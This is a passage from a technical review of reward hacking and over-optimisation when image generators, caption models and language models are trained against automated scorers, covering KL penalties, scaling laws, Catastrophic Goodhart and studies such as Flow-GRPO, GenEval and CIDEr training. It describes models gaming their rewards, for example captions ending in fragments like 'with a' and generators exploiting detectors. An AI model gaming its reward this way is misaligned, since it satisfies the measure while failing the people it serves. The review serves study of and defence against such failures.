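The policy gradient did better in every row, and clearly better for Stable Diffusion. But the task was to imitate another generator rather than match a prompt, and FID doesn't measure image-text consistency. The direct-gradient runs also used a truncated gradient and a generation process without added randomness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient type.

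Tighkhorshid and colleagues point out that direct gradients and policy gradients estimate the same gradient on average if they use the same random generation process, although they differ in how noisy the estimates are and in what each method requires. In theory, therefore, both methods favour an exploit that maximises the reward. The evidence supports the claim that direct gradients reach exploits sooner, but not that policy gradients avoid them. In the same study, the reward under the policy gradient also kept rising after image quality had stopped improving, and artefacts then appeared.

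*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes the problem to the scorer, whose output can change sharply when the image changes slightly. Training directly on the scorer's gradients exploits this sharpness most efficiently, so it should work better with a smooth scorer than a sharp one.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty is the standard way to keep training close to the original model. The policy maximises

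$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. The optimum has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Each output's share is its original share multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then rescaled so the shares add up to 1. In the small model with $\beta=0.1$, the weights before rescaling are $0.10\,e^{9}=810$ for correct images, $0.89\,e^{0.4}=1.3$ for plainly wrong ones and $0.01\,e^{10}=220$ for exploits. Correct images therefore make up 79% of the total.

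| β | Mean reward | Correct | Plainly wrong | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.14 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 37% | 59% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 58% | 0% | 42% |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 6% | 0% | 94% |

Weakening the penalty first replaces wrong images with correct ones and then correct images with exploits. The correct share peaks at about 82%, near $\beta=0.14$, but the mean reward keeps rising. A developer who looked only at the reward would choose the last row, where the scorer's agreement with people is 6%, down from 99% before training.

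The ratio of exploits to correct images is $0.1\,e^{0.1/\beta}$, where the 0.1 in the exponent is the difference between their rewards, 1.0 and 0.9. If that difference were 0.01, exploits would make up just 14% of the outputs at $\beta=0.02$. The share of exploits therefore depends as much on how far the scorer overrates them relative to correct images as on how rare they are.

In this model, every image of a given type gets the same reward, and training reaches the optimum. In practice, rewards vary within each type, and a run may stop early or never produce a particular exploit. The percentages are therefore illustrative and may not match those of a real generator.

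For image generators, the penalty is easy to calculate. Each generation step draws from a normal distribution, so the KL divergence of a step is the squared distance between the two models' predicted means, divided by twice the variance. This measures only how much the model has changed, regardless of whether the change adds a missing cat to the image or a word that misleads the scorer.

### Over-optimisation in language models

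Systematic study of this problem began with language models. Measuring how human approval changes during training takes very many ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores for their outputs.

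The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the original model, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning by policy gradient, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ isn't the penalty coefficient). For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $n=60{,}000$.

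Larger proxy models and more training data led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little. A larger language model reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how much the two methods have optimised.

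The rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train without a separate reward model. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. None of these curves gives a safe KL limit for an image scorer, whose errors may be quite different.

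### When a KL penalty fails

A policy's reward can change a lot even when its KL divergence is small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can gain an enormous reward while its KL divergence stays close to zero.

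Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy that produces such outputs with probability $10/t$ gains at least 10 points of average reward from them. For $t=1{,}000$, it does this in 1% of cases, and its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.08. For $t=1{,}000{,}000$, it does this once in 100,000 cases, and the divergence is about 0.00015. The gain is the same, but almost every output is as good or bad as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

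The penalty works much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value can then grow without limit as the penalty weakens, provided the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models for language and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails, although the results for one set of random inputs were ambiguous.

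Many image scorers can't fail catastrophically in this sense because their scores are bounded. VQAScore is a probability, and GenEval returns a pass or a fail. For a reward between 0 and 1, the average reward and the share of correct images can each change by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, which is 10 percentage points at a divergence of 0.02. But the bound also limits how much training can improve the generator, and at the divergences needed for large gains, it no longer rules anything out.

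A bounded reward doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation either. Rewards in the small model never exceed 1, yet the share of correct images falls to 6%. The scorer's errors in that model depend on the true value, because it overrates only wrong images. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors probably depend on the true value in practice too.

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty does more than slow training down. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for image generators in *Flow-GRPO*. With a well-chosen penalty, training took longer but matched the GenEval score of a run without one, and image quality stayed close to the original model's. This may be because GenEval ignores most of the background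 and style, so a penalty can preserve them without lowering the reward. But if an exploit earns more reward than a correct image, a penalty can't favour the correct image without lowering the reward.

A KL penalty can slow training considerably because it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. In *GARDO* (2025), a run with the penalty had reached a GenEval score of only 0.72 after 400 steps. A developer therefore has to choose the penalty's strength by checking the images rather than the reward.

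### Correct images that the scorer rejects

False fails can make correct but unusual images rarer. Suppose that 90% of the correct images for a prompt are conventional and score 0.9, while 10% are unusual and score 0.6. The formula for the optimum with $\beta=0.1$ reduces the unusual images from one in ten correct images to about one in 180. With $\beta=0.05$, it reduces them to about one in 3,600. GRPO has a similar effect, since an unusual image in a group of conventional ones gets a negative advantage.

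If a prompt allows both correct images that the scorer passes and correct images that it wrongly fails, optimisation reduces only variety. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that preference rewards push generators towards recurring styles and colours, while rule-based rewards such as GenEval often lead to missing or simplified backgrounds and repeated structures. False fails may contribute to this, but rewards that ignore backgrounds would also allow it.

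False fails reduce consistency directly when the prompt requires something unusual, such as a dog with five legs. Training against a scorer that fails correct images of five-legged dogs would teach the generator to ignore the number in the prompt. A KL penalty helps little, because the original generator probably draws four legs most of the time.

False fails are also harder to notice after training than exploits, because correct images that the scorer rejects become rare and a sample of the new images may contain none. Exploits become common, so people who check the new images are likely to find them. A developer can look for false fails by having people label low-scoring images from before training, or by keeping a fixed set of correct but unusual images and checking whether the scorer accepts them.

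## Image generators trained against automated scorers

Any working training procedure raises the reward it optimizes, so a rising reward is weak evidence that a generator's images have improved. Scorers that were not used in training and people who look at the images provide better evidence.

### One generator, four rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, published in January 2026, compared rewards by changing only the reward between training runs. Each run started from Janus-Pro-1B, a model with about one billion parameters that can both interpret and generate images, and made three passes through the same prompts, or about 3,000 steps. One run used the preference scorer HPS, another used the detector Grounding DINO, and a third used the ORM, the fine-tuned vision-language judge. The fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

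The researchers tracked eight metrics during each run, including the rewards themselves. The table shows the clearest changes. DeQA is a model that rates image quality.

| Reward | Rose | Fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Grounding DINO, ORM | vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | simple scenes centred on the objects |
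| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | both, by moderate amounts | no clear drop | still oversaturated |

The HPS run was the least stable. Its metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps, so the paper's curves for that run stop there.

The simple scenes are unsurprising because a detector reward does not score the background. They can still match their prompts, so the change reduces variety but not necessarily consistency.

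VQAScore is the most informative of the metrics that no run used as a reward, because it measures image-text consistency. It did not rise steadily under any of the four rewards. Reward hacking would produce this pattern, raising the detector's score while an independent consistency scorer stayed flat. The same pattern would appear if VQAScore were too insensitive to detect a modest improvement.

### Malformed objects

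All four runs produced malformed objects, such as physically impossible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To see why the rewards didn't prevent this, the researchers collected 202 human-labeled image pairs. The images in each pair shared a prompt, but only one contained malformed objects or similar defects. The table shows which image each scorer rated higher.

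| Scorer | Clean image | Tie | Malformed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS and DeQA did no better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor gave the malformed image the higher score in 58% of pairs. These are serious failures because all three scorers are meant to reflect how good an image looks.

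The ties are harder to count as failures, because a consistency scorer should give two images the same score if both match the prompt, just as raters should accept a dog with two faces for "two dogs". *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* gives half a point for each tie, which leaves Grounding DINO with an accuracy of 58% and the ORM with 56%. When the scorers separated the images, Grounding DINO put the clean one first in 46 of 59 pairs and the ORM in 39 of 53. They also made real mistakes. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the ORM gave the clean image 0.60 and the malformed one 1.0.

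Even when a scorer is correct to give a clean image and a malformed one the same score, the tie affects training, because under GRPO equal rewards give the clean image no advantage. A detector reward therefore does little to discourage or encourage malformed objects. This explains why training would fail to remove them, but not why it would make them more common.

The evidence that training made these defects more common is weak. A scorer that the same team built to detect them showed no meaningful improvement during any run, so the defects persisted, but this doesn't show that they increased. EvalAlign, a benchmark that uses a vision-language model to rate how plausible the depicted content is, gave the untrained 1B model a score of 0.764. The four trained versions scored between 0.756 and 0.784, according to the supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement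 Learning*.

### Whether consistency improved

The researchers also scored the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. For example, the image for "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should show mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency, realism and aesthetics. The table also includes runs with Janus-Pro-7B, a larger version of the same model.

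| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

Every reward raised the small model's consistency and realism, which is evidence against the view that training only exploited the scorers. Oddly, though, HPS improved WISE consistency slightly more than the detector did, even though the HPS run lowered both the detector's score and the ORM's. A detector reward is also unlikely to teach a model facts such as what people eat at the Mid-Autumn Festival. Some of the gain may come from clearer objects that GPT-4o can recognise more easily.

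Most of the gain disappeared with the larger model. Grounding DINO and the ORM raised its consistency by only about 0.01, which could be noise, since the results don't include margins of error. HPS lowered its consistency and realism, and Grounding DINO lowered its realism. Only the combined reward produced a clear gain in consistency.

The results are clearer on LMM4LMM, which uses fine-tuned models as judges. Training against Grounding DINO raised the small model's image-text correspondence score from 0.506 to 0.537 and the large model's from 0.542 to 0.557. Training against the ORM raised them to 0.542 and 0.556, respectively. Training against HPS left the small model's score almost unchanged and lowered the large model's to 0.521.

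These results suggest that the two consistency rewards improved consistency modestly, and by less when the starting model was better. The strongest case of reward hacking came from training the larger model with HPS, where GPT-4o's aesthetic rating rose from 0.553 to 0.653 while consistency and realism both fell. However, all of these judges are also automated scorers and may share some errors with the rewards.

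### Training on GenEval's detector

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GenEval's detection pipeline as the reward. This generator uses flow matching, which normally turns a given pattern of noise into an image along a fixed path. GRPO needs randomness at each step to explore different images and to calculate how probable each step was. Their method, Flow-GRPO, therefore adds noise at every step and adjusts the path so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. To save time, it generates training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, so the detector scores rougher images than the finished generator will produce.

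The reward gives partial credit. For a prompt that asks for $N_{\text{ref}}$ objects, an image in which the detector finds $N_{\text{gen}}$ gets

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}.$$

If a prompt asks for three cats, an image with two gets a reward of 0.67, so the generator can learn from near misses. For prompts that specify position or colour, an image gets part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the detector also finds the right position or colour. The training prompts come from GenEval's templates, and Liu and colleagues removed any that matched the test prompts, including those that differed only in the order of the objects.

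Training raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. The score for position rose from 0.24 to 0.99, for counting from 0.50 to 0.95, and for two objects with a colour each from 0.52 to 0.86.

The generator was also trained with two other rewards. One was PickScore, and the other measured how accurately the generator drew the words on a sign. A program read the sign and counted the single-character corrections needed to match the requested text. The reward was 1 minus the ratio of that count to the length of the requested text. If a sign should read "OPEN" and one letter is wrong, the reward is 0.75.

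They trained generators with each reward, with and without a KL penalty, then evaluated them with five other metrics on DrawBench, which has a much wider range of prompts. Higher scores are better on all five metrics.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
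| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text on signs | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text on signs | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

The two GenEval runs have the same task score, so a developer who looked only at GenEval couldn't have told the generators apart. But without the penalty, DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward dropped by half. The damage also extended to prompts quite unlike the training prompts.

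The drop is clearer evidence of worse image quality than of worse consistency, because DeQA measures only quality. ImageReward and UnifiedReward combine quality with consistency, so their lower scores could come from either. The model trained without a penalty may have drawn the right objects in ugly images. In that case, GenEval would be an incomplete reward but not necessarily a wrong one.

When the PickScore runs had no KL penalty, all five metrics improved, but the images converged on a single style and different random starts produced nearly identical results. Adding the penalty prevented this, though the final PickScore was 0.1 points lower. Liu and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, and they acknowledge that some reward hacking still occurred on certain prompts.

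### How to read a GenEval score of 0.95

After training, the Stable Diffusion model scores 0.95 on GenEval, higher than much stronger generators. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which is larger and newer, scored almost 20 points lower in the 2025 audit by Kamath and colleagues. It got 75.4% on the original prompts, although people accepted 93.1% of its images.

The comparison does show that training taught the generator to draw objects that the detector recognises far more reliably than Gemini's. People accepted 93.1% of Gemini's images, 17.7 points more than GenEval did, so GenEval must have rejected at least 19% of the images that people accepted. It rejected only 5% of all the trained generator's images, including any that were wrong.

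The detector's score doesn't show that the trained generator follows prompts better than Gemini. If 95% of the generator's images are correct and the detector judges every image correctly, the score is 0.95. The score is also 0.95 if only 80% are correct but the detector accepts all of those and three quarters of the mismatches. Human labels would distinguish these cases. Gemini's developers may not have trained it to satisfy this detector, in which case the two models' scores measure rather different things.

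However, there is good evidence that a large part of the improvement is real. Liu and colleagues trained a version on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others, where the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. They also trained on prompts for two to four objects and tested on five or six, where accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48. An exploit that depended on how the detector reacts to one kind of object would probably not transfer to others. But GenEval's detector scored these tests too, so an exploit that works for any object could also have raised these scores.

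T2I-CompBench++ is a more independent check because it scores position and counting with UniDet, a different detector, and uses different rules. The table shows the results for the generator trained on GenEval's prompts.

| T2I-CompBench++ category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right, above and below | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Counting | 0.593 | 0.675 |
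| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

The position score nearly doubled, so the generator probably learned to place objects where the prompt puts them. Counting improved much less than it did on GenEval. This may be because the prompts are harder, with up to eight objects, or because part of the GenEval gain came from drawing objects that GenEval's detector separates easily. Texture, which is not part of GenEval, got slightly worse.

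GenEval 2 could be another independent check on a generator trained with the original GenEval, but only while developers keep it out of the reward. By June 2026, *Flow-DPPO* had used GenEval 2's score as a training reward. A high GenEval 2 score for a generator trained that way is open to the same question as the 0.95 here. The scorer's AUROC of 94.5% was measured on images from generators that, as far as the audit shows, had not been trained against it.

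### Preference scorers as rewards

The collapse of variety in the PickScore run had a precedent in 2023, when Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train a generator that came to produce nearly identical images. The reward was an aesthetic predictor, and each of the 45 prompts was the name of a common animal. A scorer that rates one image at a time doesn't reward variety, so a generator gets the highest average score by repeating whichever image scores best. The aesthetic predictor also doesn't receive the prompt, which removes the main reason for images of different animals to differ.

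Preference scorers that do receive the prompt had mixed effects on consistency. Clark and colleagues trained a generator for longer on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. The trained generator almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original model followed it less than half the time. But it also produced richly detailed images for prompts that called for a simpler style, a consistency error that the reward probably caused.

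They had trained a small set of additional weights and left the original ones unchanged, so they could weaken the effect of training afterwards by scaling down the added weights. In their experiments, this limited over-optimisation better than a KL penalty or early stopping did. Liu and colleagues got good results from a KL penalty, but with a different generator, training method and rewards, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

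HPSv3, released in 2025, led to similar problems. Kao and colleagues used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO for up to 500 steps. For a prompt that asked only for a conical chef hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, the trained generator added a person, and the image still got a high HPSv3 score. An extra person doesn't contradict the prompt, but the image also scored poorly under rules about the prompt's details. Kao and colleagues report that image quality visibly declined during training while the reward rose. These problems occurred despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

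The paper compares HPSv3 and PickScore with its own reward, in which a vision-language model applies a weighted list of written rules. The table shows overall scores on two automated benchmarks that measure how well images follow their prompts.

| Reward | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
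| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| Rules learned from HPSv3 data | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| Rules learned from PickScore data | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

The HPSv3 run's effect on consistency depends on the benchmark. The generator gained 3.5 points on TIIF's short prompts, where its score for drawing text rose from 45.7 to 62.0, but lost 2.2 points on UniGenBench++'s short prompts, where its score for actions fell from 61.1 to 55.5. One bad image of a chef hat is therefore not typical of everything the generator learned.

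The written rules show unusually directly how preference data can work against consistency. One rule learned from HPSv3's data favours "compositional impact and atmospheric depth over literal semantic accuracy", such as the right number of objects, if the image looks much better. Its weight was 0.76, compared with 0.50 for a rule that the image should include every requested object. A reward trained on the same choices without written rules may well contain a similar trade-off.

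### Runs with little visible hacking

Some training runs raise the reward substantially with little sign of damage. *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adapted Flow-GRPO to discrete flow models, which represent an image as a sequence of tokens and revise them over several steps. The generator, FUDOKI, uses 576 tokens per image. Without a KL penalty, training on GenEval raised its GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.93, and training on PickScore raised its PickScore from 20.87 to 23.00.

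The researchers checked for reward hacking using automated scores on DrawBench, including HPSv3, ImageReward, UnifiedReward, DeQA and the aesthetic score. The PickScore run raised all five, and the GenEval run raised all but the aesthetic score, which fell slightly. The researchers concluded that there was no evident reward hacking across these metrics.

These metrics can detect some kinds of damage. DeQA scores fell sharply when Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval without a penalty, so a similar decline in FUDOKI's images would probably have shown up. The result is therefore evidence against a general loss of image quality.

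A rise in all the scores is weak evidence against a collapse of variety. In Liu and colleagues' PickScore run, the scores on DrawBench all rose while the images converged on one style, and FUDOKI's PickScore run showed the same pattern of scores. Scores for single images can't distinguish a varied generator from a collapsed one, so a developer would have to generate several images per prompt and measure how much they differ.

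Malformed objects could also go unnoticed. In the test with 202 pairs, DeQA and the aesthetic predictor did not help identify the clean image, and ImageReward still ranked the malformed image higher in almost a third of pairs. DrawBench would also be unlikely to reveal an exploit that appears only on GenEval-style prompts, because it uses other prompts and none of the scorers checks objects one by one.

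The starting point may also have hidden some damage. FUDOKI's initial score of 0.61 comes from generating images without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. With guidance, the untrained model's published score is 0.77, so the gain over its normal use is 16 points, not 32. Clark and colleagues suggested that reward training can make up for missing guidance. If that happened here, it may explain part of the rise in the other scores, and it could have masked a decline from some other cause.

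Wan and colleagues also trained on GenEval with a KL penalty. The runs with and without the penalty both reached 0.93 after 3,300 steps, but most of the other scores were significantly higher with it. Training without the penalty therefore lost some quality or consistency unnecessarily, even though most scores rose.

### Human ratings of trained generators

Kao and colleagues asked 30 graduate students to compare the generators after training. Each student picked the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. The images came from the original generator, one trained on a conventional preference scorer, one trained on rules from an earlier method, and one trained on the paper's own rules. The students didn't know which generator had made each image, and the order was random. They were told to consider both image quality and the match to the prompt, with particular attention to objects, attributes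 and positions.

Thirty people judged the same 20 sets of images and chose the generator trained on the new rules 44.8% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The reported 95% interval, 40.7% to 48.9%, treats their 600 choices as independent. But an image that happened to turn out well for one prompt could win all 30 votes. If everyone had agreed on every prompt, there would be only 20 independent results, and the interval would be about plus or minus 22 points. The true margin lies between that and the reported 4 points.

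The study supports the new reward over the alternatives as a group. It gives no separate figures for the other three generators, so it can't show whether people preferred the generator trained on a conventional preference scorer to the untrained one. That comparison would reveal reward hacking. People also chose only the best image, so their choices don't separate consistency from looks.

A more direct test would be to have people judge one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, which would cost little compared with these training runs. If they accepted 93% of the images, the 95% interval would be about plus or minus 2 points. Judging images for the same prompts from before and after training would show how much of a rise in score from 0.63 to 0.95 people can see, and how often the detector wrongly passes or fails the trained generator's images.

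## Caption writers trained against automated scorers

A captioning model can leave out parts of the image, so its output determines which claims a scorer checks. Suppose the model gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A caption with two details is then entirely true 81% of the time, and a caption with ten details only 35%. A reward for truth alone therefore favours short, vague captions, but long captions that include guesses do better if only detail is rewarded.

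The right balance between coverage and correctness depends on the reader. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which some visually impaired people valued coverage more and others valued correctness more. It also cites a captioning contest whose judges valued correctness more than specific detail.

### CIDEr and self-critical training

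The standard reward for captions used to ignore the image. CIDEr compares a caption with several human-written captions of the same image, and *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018) describes it as a measure of consensus. It splits each text into n-grams, which are runs of one to four words. An n-gram gets a higher weight if it is frequent in the text and a lower one if it appears in the captions of many images, so "bench" counts for more than "a". If $g_n(c)$ is the vector of weights for n-grams of length $n$ in caption $c$, and $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the human captions, then

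$$\text{CIDEr}(c)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g_n(c),g_n(s_j)\big).$$

Published scores include constant multipliers and often exceed 100. A variant called CIDEr-D adds a length penalty and limits the credit for repeated words.

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used CIDEr-D as a reward. For each image $I$, the model writes one caption $w^s$ by drawing each word at random from its predicted probabilities, and another, $\hat w$, by always taking the most probable word. The update follows

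$$\big(r(w^s)-r(\hat w)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(w^s\mid I).$$

This is a policy gradient method whose baseline is the score of the model's normal output. Training makes a randomly sampled caption more likely if it scores above that baseline and less likely if it scores below.

Training one captioning model with CIDEr as the reward raised its CIDEr score from 90.9 to 106.3, and three other metrics that compare captions with human ones rose too. Rewarding METEOR instead raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr to 80.5. Even metrics that use the same human captions can therefore move in opposite directions.

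### Broken endings and generic wording

In Rennie and colleagues' work, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" at first accounted for most of the gain in CIDEr-D, despite its safeguards. Many human captions contain "with a", so a caption that ended with those words could still match them. Rennie and colleagues report that counting the end of the sentence as a word completely solved the problem. A caption that stops after "with a" then contains the sequence "a, end", which is rare in human captions, and it gets no credit for ending as they do. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) used the same remedy against endings such as "a woman is talking to a".

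Ending a caption mid-phrase can raise its reward substantially. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, found such broken endings in 46.4% of captions from a model trained on CIDEr, and in none from the same model before that training. One such caption, "A tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1. Removing the broken endings lowered the model's average score from 101.8 to 96.1.

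Guo and colleagues then restricted the model to four-word sequences that occurred at least five times in human captions. For a stronger version of the model, this lowered CIDEr, the reward, from 105.7 to 102.0. But in 1,000 comparisons, people preferred the restricted model's captions 400 times and the unrestricted model's 251 times, with the rest tied.

Models can also evade CIDEr-D's length penalty. Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021) found in *CIDEr-R* that, on datasets with long descriptions, models trained on CIDEr-D matched the length of the human captions partly by repeating the same word several times. *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) also reports repetitions and bad endings after CIDEr training.

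Generic wording is a subtler problem. If only one person in five mentions a rainbow, the word "rainbow" can match only one of the five human captions, so common phrases are safer. About 41% of the captions from Guo and colleagues' unrestricted model were word-for-word copies of training captions, compared with 22% for the restricted one. They don't report this figure for the model before CIDEr training, so the reward may not be the cause.

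### Invented objects and CHAIR

A fluent but false caption can score well on CIDEr. In one example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a captioning model described a woman talking on a phone while sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. CIDEr scored this caption 61% higher than one that mentioned only the woman and the phone.

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed CHAIR to measure such inventions. It has a version that counts mentions and a version that counts captions:

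$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

CHAIR uses a list of synonyms to find mentions of the 80 COCO object categories in each caption. It then compares the mentioned objects with those that people labelled in the image or named in their own captions. Unlike the detector-based scorers for generated images, CHAIR relies on human annotations, so it can't score an image without them.

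The table compares five captioning models before and after self-critical training on CIDEr. The last two columns give CHAIR by caption, in percent.

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Captions with an invented object, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4 | 13.6 |
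| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

CIDEr rose for all five models, but the three that had invented the fewest objects invented more after training. The increase for TopDown is far too large to be chance in a test set of 5,000 images. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, since the reward rose while the captions became less accurate. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise invented objects enough. A plausible guess may even raise the score on average, because an object typical of a scene often appears in the human captions.

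### How omission improves CHAIR

CHAIR would be a poor reward by itself, because a model can improve its score by naming fewer objects. Suppose image A, with its three cats to the left of a red bench, also shows a bicycle and a potted plant. All four kinds of object are COCO categories, and recall here is the share of them that the caption mentions.

| Caption | Objects mentioned | Invented | CHAIR by mention | Recall |
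|---|---|---|---|---|
| three cats left of a red bench, with a bicycle, a potted plant and an umbrella | 5 | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| three cats left of a red bench | 2 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| two cats | 1 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| an outdoor scene | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |

The shortest captions avoid any penalty. "Two cats" does so despite the wrong number, because CHAIR checks only which objects a caption names.

The version that counts captions penalises detail especially heavily. If 5% of the objects a model mentions are invented, independently of each other, 19% of its captions that mention four objects will contain at least one invented object, compared with 46% of those that mention twelve. The version that counts mentions would stay at 5%, but a model can lower it by padding its captions with objects that are easy to recognise.

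*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) addresses this by reporting object recall next to CHAIR. It defines recall as in the table, so a model that hallucinates less only because it says less gets a lower recall score. However, a model could drop every colour, count and position from its captions without affecting either measure.

### What people found when they rated both

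Human raters can judge all of those details. Kasai and colleagues did so for 500 COCO images, using their five-point scales for precision and recall.

| Caption writer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 |

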